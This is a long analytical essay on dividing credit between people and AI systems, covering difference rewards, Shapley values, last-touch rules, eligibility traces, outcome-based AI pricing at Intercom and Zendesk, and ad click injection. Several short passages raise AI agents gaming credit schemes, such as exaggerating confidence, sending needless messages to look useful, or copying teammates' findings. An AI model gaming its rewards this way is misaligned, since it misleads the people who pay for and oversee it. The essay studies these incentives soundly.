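Clarke (1971), in *Multipart Pricing of Public Goods*, applied similar reasoning to goods that a whole group shares. Suppose three departments are considering a $90 software tool, and each has an assigned share of $30. They report that the tool is worth $60, $40 and $10 to them, which adds up to $110, so they buy it. Each department's payment depends on what would have happened had it simply reported its assigned $30:

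| Department | Reported value | Total if it had reported $30 | Payment | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $60 | $80, so no purchase | $40 | $20 |
| B | $40 | $100, so purchase | $30 | $10 |
| C | $10 | $130, so purchase | $30 | −$20 |

Department A's report changes the decision, so A pays the $40 of the cost that the others' $50 doesn't cover. Reporting a lower value can't reduce that price, but it could mean A doesn't get a tool worth $60 to it.

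Each gain in the table is a difference reward: the group's surplus minus what the surplus would have been if that member had reported $30. The actual surplus is $110 − $90 = $20. It would have been $0 if A had reported $30, $10 if B had done so, and $40 if C had done so. The difference rewards are therefore $20 for A, $10 for B and −$20 for C.

The departments pay $100 in total for a $90 tool. Clarke showed that such payments always cover the cost and usually exceed it, though in large groups the excess can be tiny. He also assumed that any refund would be a lump sum that doesn't depend on what people report, since otherwise they would have a reason to misreport again.

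The support desk has the opposite problem. If each solved case brings in $1, the desk earns $100 a week but owes $130 in difference rewards. Groves's constant partly solves this, since fixed charges totalling $30 a week would balance the books in an ordinary week without affecting anyone's incentives. But if the AI system's improvement brings in another $5, both rewards rise by $5, and the desk pays out $110 after the charges from an income of $105. Someone outside the team has to cover the gap, as Holmström's theorem implies.

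Payment by difference can also be too low to keep a useful member. If two vendors' AI systems could each handle all the cases, both vendors would earn nothing, even though the desk may value having a backup. To keep one of them, the desk would have to pay it something on top of the difference reward.

### Rewarding an AI system for what it adds to a person

When an AI system assists someone, its difference reward is the person's result with the system minus their result without it. At the support desk, this difference, or uplift, is 60 cases. Like a common reward, uplift includes help that isn't logged, but it is negative if the system makes the person's result worse. For instance, if uplift were measured by handling time, Alibaba's technical handovers would count against the system because they made chats longer.

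The measure depends heavily on what the desk includes in the result. If only solved cases count, an AI system earns nothing for resolving a simple issue that the worker would have resolved anyway, even if it saved the worker ten minutes, so the result must also include the cost of the worker's time. Intercom's flat fee for Fin has the opposite fault, since it pays the same whether the issue would have taken a worker seconds or an hour.

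Estimating uplift requires data on people working without the AI system, and nobody can observe the same chat both with and without it. A desk can randomly assign some chats to a person alone and compare the averages of the two groups. If about 70% of chats end in a solution, the desk needs about 4,200 chats in each group to measure the difference with a standard error of one percentage point. That may be precise enough to set a vendor's fee or choose between two versions of a system, but it provides little information about any single chat.

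It also does less for training than the 100-member example suggests. In that example, the noise cancelled because the baseline came from the same week and included the same contributions from everyone else. A separate group of chats has different customers and different luck, so subtracting its average removes none of the luck in the chat being scored. Under GRPO, a fixed baseline has no effect, because it drops out when the method subtracts the group mean. The AI system then learns exactly what it would learn from the common reward.

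A more useful baseline would predict how this particular worker would have handled this particular chat. The trainer would need a model of the worker to make that prediction, because the chat can't be re-run. The method of Chen and colleagues works only if the record contains everything that affects what happens next, and nobody can return a worker to the state they were in before reading a message.

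Researchers who train on uplift have so far tended to use a second AI model in place of the person. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, trained pairs of language models on mathematics problems. A Thinker wrote reasoning, and a Solver used it to produce the answer. The Thinker's reward was based on the pair's score minus the Solver's score when working alone.

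When Li and colleagues trained with GRPO, the difference reward beat a common reward in 13 of 18 comparisons across four models and up to five mathematics tests for each. On the test most similar to the training problems, the gains were only 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points. On a set of competition problems, one model scored 45.0% with the difference reward and 57.5% with the common reward. The method also used extra computation to run the Solver alone, and Li and colleagues adjusted the difference before training on it, so the subtraction may not explain all of the gains.

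The same calculation didn't work for the Solver's reward, because without a Solver there is no answer. The same problem would arise with a worker who has to approve every refund. Without the worker there would be no refunds, so the difference reward credits the worker with all of them, however little thought went into each approval.

*Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) rewards a planning model partly for the uplift its reasoning gives to another model that carries out the task. It also scores the quality of the reasoning from 0 to 1 and uses the score m to weight the uplift u:

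0.5 × (1 + m) × u

Even if the quality score is wrongly 0, half of the uplift counts, so the planner still has an incentive to help the other model.

Laidlaw and colleagues evaluated their Minecraft assistants by uplift, although they trained them with a shared reward. They compared simulated players who had an assistant with the same players building alone. In most cases, the assisted players completed at least as much of the house with fewer actions of their own. The researchers used these measures to choose the assistant for their later experiments.

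With real people, the desk has to keep the baseline up to date, because a worker who gets better at the job would solve more cases alone, and an old baseline would credit the AI system with that improvement. But measuring the baseline again means solving fewer cases. If the desk sets aside 10 of its 100 weekly cases for the person to handle alone, it can expect to solve 4 of them instead of 10. And if relying on the AI system makes the worker worse at working alone, a new baseline will be lower and the AI system's reward will go up.

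## The case for dividing the result by Shapley value

The support desk's difference rewards add up to 130 cases for a result of 100, and two interchangeable AI systems would both earn nothing. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, avoids both problems. To calculate it, suppose that the members join the team one at a time. Credit each with the amount by which the result rises when they join, then average over all the possible orders. With two members there are only two orders:

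| Order of joining | Person | AI system | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person first | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| AI system first | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Average | 55 | 45 | 100 |

In a team of n members, member i's share is

φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum covers every subset S of the other members, including the empty one, and |S| is the number of members in S. The first bracket is the weight given to S, which is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of S join before member i. The second bracket is what member i adds to S. In a team of two, both subsets have a weight of 1/2.

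### Four axioms and the only rule that meets them

Shapley started from four requirements, or axioms, for a fair division:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the team's result. (This has nothing to do with efficient effort.)
- Symmetry: two members who add the same amount to every subset of the others get the same share.
- Null player: a member who adds nothing to any subset gets nothing.
- Additivity: if the team produces two results, a member's credit for both together is the sum of the credits for each. A desk gets the same totals whether it calculates shares daily or weekly.

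He proved that only one rule meets all four, and the support desk shows why. Of its 100 cases, the person can solve 40 alone, the AI system can solve 30 alone, and the other 30 need both. The AI system adds nothing to the first part, so the person gets all 40. Likewise, the AI system gets all 30 in the second part. Neither can solve any of the third part alone, so symmetry gives them 15 each. Additivity lets the desk add these shares, which gives the person 40 + 15 = 55 and the AI system 30 + 15 = 45. The same method works for any team, although some parts are negative when members duplicate each other's work.

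The desk could also explain the rule to the worker this way: "You get credit for the cases you would have solved alone, plus half of those that took both of you." The worker can check that sum and confirm that nothing is missing. Checking is harder in larger teams, since ten members can join in more than 3.6 million orders.

The last 30 cases are split evenly by convention, not by measurement. Symmetry gives each half of Mill's scissors an equal share because nothing distinguishes them, but this doesn't answer his question. The formula also ignores what the work cost each member, unless v includes those costs. In *Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems*, Eslami (2026) subtracts each agent's running cost before calculating the shares. Because of additivity, that cost comes out of the agent's own share. If the AI system uses computing power worth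 5 cases, its share falls from 45 to 40, and the person still gets 55.

Additivity is the hardest axiom to defend as fair. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points to an alternative justification for the Shapley value, which the economist Peyton Young gave in 1985. Young replaced additivity and the null-player axiom with the single requirement that a member's share must not fall if what that member adds to each subset of the team stays the same or rises. The Shapley value is still the only rule that satisfies this requirement together with efficiency and symmetry.

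Suppose the desk buys a second AI system that does exactly what the first one does, and the result stays at 100. The Shapley value gives the person 60 and each AI system 20, because each system adds something in the orders where it joins before the other. *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this for a model's repeated attempts at a problem. Identical correct attempts split the credit for their approach equally, even though removing any one of them would change the total by much less than its share.

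Paying the second vendor makes sense if the desk wants a backup. But the person and the first vendor could drop it, still solve 100 cases, and split its share of 20 between them. Economists call a division stable, or "in the core", if no group could do better by breaking away. As Eslami notes, the Shapley value is in the core when members always make each other more productive, but it may not be when their skills overlap.

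### Proposals for teams of language models

*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (Yang, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) proposes using Shapley shares as training rewards. Its example is a team with a planner, an agent that queries a database, and an analyst that interprets the results. An evaluator scores the team's answer between 0 and 1. To estimate what a subset of the team would have achieved, the trainer replays the record up to the first message from an agent outside the subset. After that, the agents in the subset write new messages, while the others do nothing or are replaced by a fixed reference model. An agent that makes the team worse can receive a negative share.

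The trainer then divides each agent's share φ among its messages. A judge labels each message +1, 0 or −1, depending on whether it furthered the agent's overall contribution, and message t receives

r_t = φ × [1/k + λ(s_t − s̄)]

where k is the number of messages the agent sent, s_t is the label, s̄ is the agent's average label, and λ sets how much the labels matter. Suppose an agent with a share of 0.4 sent four messages with the labels +1, +1, 0 and −1. With λ = 0.2, they receive 0.16, 0.16, 0.08 and 0.

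When the team fails, the shares must add up to zero, so they give little indication of who was at fault. Yang and colleagues therefore treat failures separately. They search for the first harmful message and train the agent that sent it to prefer a better one. Later agents can still earn credit for trying to repair the damage. Yang and colleagues ran no experiments to test the proposal.

*Shapley-Coop* (Hua, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the Shapley value to set payments between agents that each pursue their own reward. In its simplest game, one agent must pull a lever, losing 1, so that the other can leave through a door and gain 10. Neither agent has an incentive to pull the lever. The Shapley value gives each agent 4.5, half of the net gain, so the agent that leaves should pay the other 5.5. Agents running on DeepSeek-V3 consistently failed at this game without negotiation, and ordinary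 negotiation helped only some of the time. When their instructions guided them to reason about contributions and payments, they cooperated and split the gain roughly according to the Shapley value.

But the formula Hua and colleagues give for longer tasks isn't the Shapley value. It replaces what an agent adds to each subset with what it adds to the full team. Since the weights add up to 1, the formula reduces to the difference reward. In the lever game, where an agent alone gains nothing, each agent would be credited with the whole 9.

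Hua and colleagues had mixed results on a more realistic task. In a simulated software company that built a body-mass calculator, the chief technology officer and the programmer each received 25% of the reward. The chief technology officer made two decisions, while the programmer wrote 45 of the 52 lines of code and fixed three bugs. Hua and colleagues' benchmark for fair shares was 5.0–11.7% for the chief technology officer and 30.9–47.1% for the programmer.

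Eslami proposes using predicted Shapley values to decide which agents to contact, and suggests they could also set prices for agents from different providers. In a simulation with eight artificial agents, a simpler rule added agents one at a time as long as each was worth more than it cost. The rule achieved 99.5% of the best possible net value with about two agents per task, while using all eight achieved 38.8%. The simulation didn't test Shapley prices. Eslami leaves open whether payments based on estimated Shapley values would stop agents from exaggerating their confidence or sending unnecessary messages to look useful.

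### SHARP and the full formula

The best-known training method with Shapley's name is SHARP, which researchers at the ride-hailing company Didi and several universities describe in *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026). A planner breaks a question into subtasks, and workers search the web or run code to complete them. One model plays all the roles. Each agent's reward combines a common reward for a correct final answer, a smaller reward for valid use of tools, and an individual credit. For worker m, this credit is

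credit_m = R(τ) − R(τ without m)

where τ is the finished run and R is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. To calculate the second term, the trainer hides the worker's output and checks whether the team still gets the answer right.

This is a difference reward. Zhang describes SHARP as sampling coalitions of agents, but the formula compares only two: the full team and the team without that worker. Li and colleagues used much the same subtraction to reward their Thinker and called it counterfactual credit.

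If two workers both find the one fact that the answer requires, SHARP gives each a credit of 0, while the Shapley value would give each 1/2. If the answer requires two facts and each worker finds one, SHARP gives each a credit of 1, while the Shapley value would again give each 1/2. The planner's credit is instead proportional to the average of the workers' credits, with negative credits counted as zero, so a harmful worker has the same effect on this part of the planner's reward as a useless one.

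SHARP's headline gains are 23.66% over single agents and 14.05% over teams of agents. Both figures compare SHARP with the average of several competitors, some of them untrained. The strongest competitor, MATPO, trains a similar team with a common reward. Across four question-answering benchmarks, SHARP averaged 32.56 and MATPO 30.81. Most of the lead came from MuSiQue, whose questions take several steps to answer. SHARP scored 50.76 there and MATPO 47.00, a gap of seven or eight questions out of 200. On FRAMES, SHARP scored 37.29 and MATPO 37.10.

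SHARP also reduced the proportion of worker calls with negative credit from 5.48% to 4.40%. About 13% had positive credit, and roughly 83% made no difference to the answer. The researchers suspect many of these calls were redundant, but this measure can't distinguish a useless worker from one whose useful finding a colleague had duplicated. The results are modest evidence for difference rewards, but they don't test the Shapley value.

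He, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained agents with the full formula in *Recursive Collective Intelligence*. The agents searched software documentation for contradictory passages, and the team's answer combined all their reports. The calculation takes little compute because the trainer can score any subset of agents by pooling their existing reports. Their example has four contradictions to find, and a correct report adds 0.25 to the score while a wrong one subtracts 0.0625. The difference rewards below follow from the same numbers.

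| Agent's reports | Common reward | Difference reward | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictions A and B | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Contradiction A and one wrong report | 0.25 | −0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| Three wrong reports | 0.25 | −0.1875 | −0.1875 |
| Total | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 |

Two agents found contradiction A, and the team would still have reported it if either one had been absent. The difference reward therefore gives nobody credit for it, while the Shapley value splits the credit between the two agents.

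After 40 training steps, 58.4% of the reports from teams of four were correct, compared with 15.3% after training on a common reward and 33.3% without training. The F1 score, which also reflects how many contradictions the team found, was 15.9, compared with 10.9 for a common reward and 10.5 without training. In teams of eight, the F1 score was 20.1, barely above the 19.5 of untrained agents, while training on a common reward reduced it to 15.8.

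One-quarter of the reward in this experiment was common reward, and agents passed on part of their Shapley shares to the colleagues whose messages they cited. He and colleagues didn't include a difference reward in the comparison. A difference reward would also have penalized agents for their own wrong reports, so the Shapley value's averaging over subsets may not explain much of the gain.

### Does Shapley credit rule out free riding?

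According to Yang and colleagues, Shapley shares distribute the reward with "no credit inflation or free-riding". That holds for a member who does nothing, because the null-player axiom gives them no share, but not for one who does a little less than they should.

Suppose the desk pays Shapley shares, using fixed estimates of 40 and 30 for what the person and the AI system would solve alone. If together they solve x cases, the person gets

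40 + (x − 70)/2 = x/2 + 5

and the AI system's vendor gets x/2 − 5. Whoever's work adds another case, each of them gets half of it. These payments depend only on the total and add up to it, so Holmström's theorem applies and they can't give both sides efficient incentives. Larger teams do worse. The full team's result has a weight of 1/n in each share, so in a team of ten, a member gets a tenth of any improvement, the same as with equal shares.

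The desk could instead measure the solo results again every week. In the earlier example of two workers who produce e₁ + e₂, Shapley shares would then pay each worker what they produced, and both would work efficiently. But an employer who can see each worker's output separately doesn't need the Shapley value.

The problem remains for work that helps only when the members act together. Suppose the vendor can improve the AI system's handover summaries so that the team solves 110 cases instead of 100, but neither member solves more alone. The vendor's share rises by 5 cases. If the improvement costs as much as 6 cases are worth, the vendor won't make it, even though the team would be 4 cases better off.

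A trainer can avoid this by scaling up the shares, since training rewards don't have to add up to the result. He et al. multiply each share by the number of agents. If four agents can achieve a result only together, each then receives the full value of that result.

Copying a teammate is another way to free ride. Yang and colleagues argue that duplicating someone's work earns almost nothing, but this depends on how the trainer calculates v(S). In their scheme, the remaining agents write new messages when a teammate is absent, so an agent that only copies has nothing to copy and earns nothing. He and colleagues write that splitting the credit removes the incentive to copy, but an agent can still gain by copying under their scheme. They pool reports that the agents have already made, so an agent that copies a colleague's finding gets half the credit without doing the work, and a vendor that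 entered the same copier twice would get two-thirds.

### When a member can choose how to get the result

So far, the team's method has been fixed, but in practice a member often chooses it. For example, a software engineer can build a feature on an existing open-source library or write everything herself. Doron-Arad and Mossel prove in *It Pays to Brag?* (2026) that Shapley credit can lead her to make the worse choice.

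In their model, a creator picks one of several routes to a result. Let v(S, x) be the value that the members of S contribute to route x. A credit rule divides the full value of the chosen route among the creator and the people whose work she could have used, and nobody's credit can be negative. The theorem concerns rules that meet three axioms. Efficiency is the same as before. Nullity means that someone who contributes nothing to any possible route gets nothing. Submodularity means, roughly, that overlapping contributions shouldn't earn extra credit when considered together. Formally, for any two value functions v and w,

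φ(max(v, w)) + φ(min(v, w)) ≤ φ(v) + φ(w)

where max and min take the larger and smaller value for each subset and route. Additivity implies submodularity: the maximum and minimum of two numbers add up to the same total as the numbers themselves, so under additivity the two sides are equal.

Doron-Arad and Mossel prove that when there are at least two routes, no rule that meets these axioms can guarantee that a creator who has something to contribute earns most from a most valuable route. They first show that the unused routes can't affect anyone's credit:

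1. Split v into two parts, u for the values on the chosen route and w for the values on all the others.
2. On the chosen route, w is worth nothing. The credits for w must therefore add up to zero, and since none can be negative, they are all zero.
3. For any subset and route, at most one of u and w is above zero. Their maximum is therefore v and their minimum is 0, so by submodularity nobody gets more credit for v than for u.
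4. The credits for v and the credits for u both add up to the value of the chosen route. Since nobody gets more for v, and the totals are equal, everyone gets the same for both.

A case with two players completes the proof. The creator can take a route that is worth a small amount δ and is entirely her own work, or one that is worth 1 and rests entirely on a colleague's work. Since only the chosen route counts, nullity and efficiency determine all the credits:

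| Route | Total value | Creator's credit | Colleague's credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her own work | δ | δ | 0 |
| The colleague's work | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The creator prefers her own route however small δ is. If δ is 0.01, she gives up 99% of the possible value. No refinement of the Shapley value that accounts for the unused routes can solve this, because adding symmetry and full additivity to the axioms leaves only the ordinary Shapley value of the chosen route.

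The example is extreme because the creator gets no credit for choosing the better route. Suppose instead that she and her colleague are both needed for the better route. The Shapley value then gives her 1/2, and she takes the worse route only if δ is above 1/2. But if the better route requires nine colleagues, her share is 1/10, and she would choose a route of her own worth just 0.11. The model also leaves out effort. Using a library usually saves the engineer a lot of work, which is a reason to use it even if someone else gets the credit. A coding agent would lack that reason if its reward included no penalty for using computing power.

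A difference reward avoids the problem if its baseline doesn't depend on the creator's choice. The amounts in the Shapley formula do depend on that choice, because the formula measures her contribution against what her colleague achieves without her, which is 1 on the better route and nothing on her own route.

Doron-Arad and Mossel show that giving up submodularity is enough to make the axioms compatible with good incentives. One rule that works divides the value of the chosen route equally among everyone who could have contributed to any route. The creator then gets δ/2 for her own route and 1/2 for the better one. The same number of people share the credit whichever route she chooses, so she gets the most by choosing the most valuable one.

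This rule has drawbacks. The creator receives half the credit for a route she contributed nothing to, because she could have taken a worse one. If she does take the worse one, her colleague receives half the credit for work that nobody used. A person who could have made a trivial improvement to one route gets as much credit as someone who did nearly all the work. Somebody also has to list all the routes the creator didn't take. With ten people on the list, each gets only a tenth of the benefit of working harder. The rule isn't unique either. Doron-Arad and Mossel give another that weights people by what they could achieve alone, so the axioms no longer determine how much anyone should get.

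For training, it is simpler to give up efficiency, the requirement that the shares add up to the result. A common reward gives the creator and her colleague each 1 for the better route and δ for the worse one, so the creator does best by choosing the better route.

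## The case for crediting whoever was closest to the result

At most support desks, the last-touch rule is very easy to apply because it uses only the record of who closed each ticket, which everyone can see. A Shapley value would have to be estimated, because nobody knows how many cases the person or the AI system would have solved alone. The buyer and the vendor also have little to argue about under the last-touch rule, because both can read the same log. The rule gives exactly 100 cases' worth of credit for 100 solved cases, so the desk can afford to pay it.

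The rule is less arbitrary than it looks. Suppose the AI system sees every case first, closes the 30 it can solve alone and passes the other 70 to the worker, who closes them. Last-touch credit is then 30 for the AI system and 70 for the worker. The Shapley calculation gives the same two numbers for the order in which the AI system joins first. The Shapley value averages over every possible order, while the last-touch rule uses the order in which the work happened.

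However, that order may just be a routing setting. If the worker saw each case first, closed 40 and left the rest for the AI system to finish, the worker would get credit for 40 cases and the AI system for 60. Whoever comes second gets credit for the 30 cases that need both.

### The name on the code change

The software team's equivalent of the closed ticket is the author's name on each saved change to the code. Colleagues and managers read those names as a record of who did the work. The record takes no effort to keep, but its accuracy depends on the software that writes it.

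People can settle disputes with a log only while both sides trust whoever controls what goes into it. According to It's FOSS, a Microsoft product manager proposed the change to a default setting that made VS Code credit Copilot falsely, and a colleague merged it without a release note. Windows Central reported that VS Code then credited Copilot even when programmers had disabled the AI features.

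### Recency weighting in reinforcement learning

A softer version of the rule gives the last step the most credit and each earlier step a little less. Daley, Machado and White (2024) explain in *Demystifying the Recency Heuristic in Temporal-Difference Learning* that this is a sensible default because perfect credit assignment would require precise knowledge of how the environment works. Without that knowledge, a learner can at least assume that an action is more likely to have caused a reward that came soon afterwards.

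The standard way to do this is with eligibility traces. The learner keeps an estimate v(s) of how much reward will follow from each situation s. After each step, it calculates how wrong the estimate was:

δ_t = R_t + γ × v(S_{t+1}) − v(S_t)

where R_t is the reward at step t, S_t is the situation at that step, and γ, between 0 and 1, is the discount on later rewards. Each situation also has a trace z(s), which records how recently the learner was there. At every step, the learner

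1. multiplies all the traces by γλ, where λ is between 0 and 1 and sets how slowly credit fades,
2. adds 1 to the trace of the current situation, and
3. changes every estimate v(s) by α × δ_t × z(s), where α is the size of the learning step.

Consider a chat with three steps: the AI system answers, the AI system hands over, and the worker solves the problem, which earns a reward of 1. Let γ = 1, λ = 0.5 and α = 0.1, and start all the estimates at 0. Nothing changes until the reward arrives, when δ is 1:

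| Step | Trace when the reward arrives | Change in the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI system answers | 0.25 | +0.025 |
| AI system hands over | 0.5 | +0.05 |
| Worker solves the problem | 1 | +0.1 |

In the first chat, the AI system's answer gets a quarter of the credit that the worker's solution gets, whatever it contributed. If the same three steps keep leading to a reward of 1, all three estimates rise towards 1, because the estimates for the earlier steps keep rising after the last one has stopped changing. Recency weighting here affects how fast the learner reaches the right estimates, but not what they are. With a fee, by contrast, a vendor that receives a quarter of the money for its part in a chat never gets the rest.

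Daley and colleagues proved that learning reaches the correct estimates whenever the weight on an error never increases with its delay. If this condition is broken, the estimates can move steadily away from the correct values, even in a tiny problem. Their counterexample has two situations, and the learner switches between them 60% of the time. There are no rewards, so the correct estimates are both 0. Suppose the estimates start at 1 and −1, and the learner corrects each one using the error from a step later. By then it has usually switched, so it tends to apply the correction that the other situation needed. With γ = 0.9, a full update moves the estimates to about 1.21 and −1.21 on average, and they keep moving away from 0. Using the immediate error instead would bring them to −0.18 and 0.18.

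Recency weighting is nonetheless used less than it was in training language models, because their attempts are so long. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) examines PPO, a training method that learns value estimates alongside the model. With λ = 0.95, a common setting for video games, the final reward shrinks by 5% for each token back from the end. A token 100 places back receives 0.6% of it, and one 1,000 places back receives practically nothing.

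Early tokens then depend on the learned estimates to pass credit back to them. *TPPO* (2026) describes the extreme case of λ = 0, where a token's credit is just the change in estimated value right after it, except at the very end. This works well if the estimates are good, but *SPPO* (2026) found that they barely distinguished correct attempts from incorrect ones until near the end. It describes γ = λ = 1, or no fading, as standard for long reasoning tasks. *GRPO-λ* (2025) tried giving early tokens more weight than late ones, which worked better than the classic fading trace in some mathematics training.

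Traces share another limit with every rule based on a log. *Expected Eligibility Traces* (2020) points out that they credit only the steps that happened, not other steps that could have led to the same place. A difference reward requires information about those alternatives, which a closed ticket doesn't contain.

### What Fin's contract pays for

Crediting whoever was closest to the result is easier to justify in contracts, where someone has to send an invoice. *Outcome Unit Gross Margin Is the Test of Outcome-Based AI Pricing* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) cites a survey in which 23% of companies building AI products charged by outcome, up from 18% six months earlier.

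Fin's published terms, as of September 2026, show what such a contract has to define. Intercom charges $49 a month for a plan that includes the first 50 outcomes, then $0.99 for each additional outcome. It charges at most once per conversation, however many questions Fin answers.

| What happens | Charge |
|---|---|
| The customer confirms that Fin's answer helped | Yes |
| The customer gets an answer and is silent for 24 hours | Yes |
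| A frustrated customer gets an answer and simply leaves | Yes |
| A worker joins after Fin has answered, and the customer hasn't asked for more help | Yes |
| Fin completes a procedure that the buyer set up to end with a handover | Yes |
| The customer asks for a person | No |
| Fin detects frustration and hands the chat over | No |
| Fin asks a clarifying question and the customer never replies | No |
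| The customer comes back to the same conversation for more help | Refunded |

The contract departs from a strict last-touch rule in two places. If a worker joins after Fin has answered, Fin still gets the credit, even though the worker may be the last to act. According to Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, Intercom's guide to the terms, this holds even if the worker closes the conversation by hand, as long as Fin hadn't escalated it. Intercom also charges for a planned handover, crediting Fin even though somebody else finishes the work. This second departure seems useful because it gives the vendor a reason to prepare the case well for the worker.

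Most of the safeguards concern when a customer's silence counts as a resolution. In May 2026, Fin's terms started the 24-hour period at its last reply. By September they started it at its last answer, so a clarifying question no longer starts the period. But the refund applies only if the customer returns to the same conversation, so the charge remains if they phone instead or give up and buy from a competitor. Sher also lists an exception to the rule about asking for a person. If Fin is set to collect information before a handover and the customer goes silent without providing it, Intercom counts the conversation as resolved and charges for it.

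Suppose 100 customers send questions that are too vague to answer with confidence. If Fin guesses, 60 customers get the right answer, 20 get a wrong one and ask for a person, and 20 get a wrong one and leave. Under these terms, Intercom charges for the 60 and for the 20 who left, which comes to $79.20. If Fin asks a clarifying question first, 20 customers don't reply and the other 80 get the right answer. Intercom again earns $79.20, even though Fin solved 20 more problems. The rule about unanswered questions protects buyers from paying for abandoned chats, but it also gives Intercom less reason to have Fin ask.

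The vendor earns $0 for handing over a hard case immediately, unless the buyer has set up a procedure for it, while any answer has some chance of earning $0.99. The payment gap is larger in the sales version. According to Sher, the vendor earns $9.99 when Fin decides that a prospective buyer meets the seller's criteria and $0.99 when it decides that they don't, so a borderline case is worth about ten times as much if Fin approves it.

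These incentives don't show that Intercom acts on them. When Fin launched, inflating the count would have lost Intercom money. Rike and Buchanan report that the company expected to spend $1.21 delivering each resolution and lose 22 cents on it. Fin has since become profitable, so Intercom now gains from each extra resolution. But it also needs customers to renew, and it lets them open every conversation they were charged for. A buyer who read 50 of the silent ones would soon notice if many had gone badly.

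The incentive could also reach the model without anyone at Intercom intending it. If the resolutions used to train Fin's model include customers who left without replying, training would reinforce the answers those customers received, whether good or discouraging.

### A rival's terms

The closest thing to evidence of a problem is a single complaint about a competitor, Zendesk. In the discussion under its post *We are excited to launch AI agents and automated resolutions!*, a customer asked in May 2024 why its count of automated resolutions included conversations where "the user just left" with the problem clearly unsolved. The complaint suggests that Zendesk miscounted, not that it set out to be paid for failures.

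Zendesk's rules have since become stricter than Fin's. Under the terms Zendesk introduced on 18 May 2026, a conversation has to stay quiet for 72 hours, and then a language model reads it to judge whether the customer got what they needed. Only conversations that pass count against the buyer's allowance. Zendesk calls a conversation that fails this check "contained" and doesn't charge the buyer for it.

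This would remove the charge for many of the frustrated customers who leave, but it gives up part of the easy checking that made proximity attractive. Judging whether an answer was satisfactory is harder than checking whether 72 hours have passed, and two readers can disagree. The chat also doesn't show whether the customer's printer worked afterwards. The seller runs the test, too. When Zendesk announced new outcome-based plans in November 2026, it said that it evaluates the quality and completeness of each outcome itself.

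The two companies treat handovers in opposite ways. If Zendesk's AI agent checks a customer's identity, collects the details and passes the case to a worker who solves it, Zendesk counts this as an "assisted escalation" and deducts nothing from the allowance. The worker gets all the credit, as under a strict last-touch rule. Buyers may like the price, but the vendor gets no direct payment for making a handover go well, and in Alibaba's experiment customers and workers lost most from bad handovers.

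### What advertisers learned from last-touch rules

Online advertisers have used last-touch rules for much longer. A customer may see ads on different websites before buying, and the rule gives the last ad all the credit for the sale. Berman (2018), in *Beyond the Last Touch*, cites a survey in which 54% of advertisers used this method. Its popularity is a weak argument for it, since most attribution methods in common use have no formal justification, as *Shapley Meets Uniform* notes.

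Berman modelled an advertiser that bids for ads on two websites, or publishers, against rivals that each use only one. A customer may visit either publisher, both or neither, and can buy after any ad. The main analysis assumes decreasing returns, so a second ad persuades fewer people than the first. Suppose that one ad produces 10 sales per 100 customers and a second adds only 5:

| Publisher | Last-touch credit | Shapley value | Difference reward |
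|---|---|---|---|
| Visited first | 10 | 7.5 | 5 |
| Visited second | 5 | 7.5 | 5 |
| Total | 15 | 15 | 10 |

In Berman's model, the last-touch rule favours popular publishers and those that customers visit early, although many marketers assume it favours whoever comes last. As the table shows, this is because the first ad gets credit for all 10 of its immediate sales, even though the second ad would have made 5 of them anyway. An advertiser who assumes the first ad added all 10 sales bids too much for early ads and buys more ads than is profitable.

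With decreasing returns, Berman found no case in which last-touch credit earned the advertiser more than both alternatives, which were using Shapley values and not attributing sales to publishers at all. Last-touch credit beat no attribution only if customers had less than a one-in-three chance of visiting the less popular publisher. Most customers then saw at most one ad, so there was little shared credit to assign wrongly. Shapley values did even better in those markets, but when both publishers were popular and sales were valuable, no attribution could be best.

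The damage was limited. Every method secured more than 85% of the best possible profit even in its worst case, and last-touch credit sometimes improved the allocation of ads across the market. Much of what the advertiser lost went to the publishers. No method of dividing the revenue could have been perfect, because Berman shows that attribution is subject to Holmström's theorem.

The finding about early publishers depends on ads partly replacing each other. If the first ad instead made the second more effective, so that it produced 15 sales rather than 5, the last-touch rule would credit the second publisher with the whole improvement. A support desk where the person and the AI system need each other is closer to this case, so the rule does favour whoever comes last there.

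### Click injection

Real publishers, unlike those in Berman's model, can fake a touch. App developers often pay a bounty, typically 50 cents to $3, to whoever supplied the last click before a customer installed their app. In 2018, BuzzFeed News published findings by Kochava, a company that tracks such clicks, about seven apps from Cheetah Mobile and a keyboard app from Kika Tech.

According to Kochava, the Cheetah apps used their permissions to watch for new downloads. When one began, they checked whether it carried a bounty and sent a click in the user's name, a technique called click injection. The bounty was payable only once somebody had opened the new app, so the Cheetah apps could also open it without the user's knowledge. The keyboard also watched what people searched for in the app store and sent clicks for several apps they might install, which is called click flooding. Neither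 technique helped to bring about any installations.

Both companies denied wrongdoing, and Cheetah blamed advertising software from other firms. Google investigated and removed one app from each company, which together had more than 250 million downloads. BuzzFeed News' *Google Removed Two Popular Cheetah Mobile And Kika Tech Apps* reported that Google had found the code in the apps themselves. The practice seems to have been widespread. AppsFlyer, another tracking company, judged 25% of a billion installations to be fraudulent, though it benefits if the problem looks large.

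A difference reward would have paid nothing for an injected click, since the user was already installing the app. The last-touch rule paid in full because it depends on when a click came, not on whether the click had any effect. Google kept the rule but improved the record of where users came from. Kleidermacher (2018), in *Tackling ads abuse in apps and SDKs*, recommends a Google service that tells advertisers who originally sent the user to the app store, which makes it harder to get credit for a fake click generated after the download began. Kleidermacher also reports finding the same abuse in three packages of advertising code that other developers had built into their apps, mostly without knowing what the code did.

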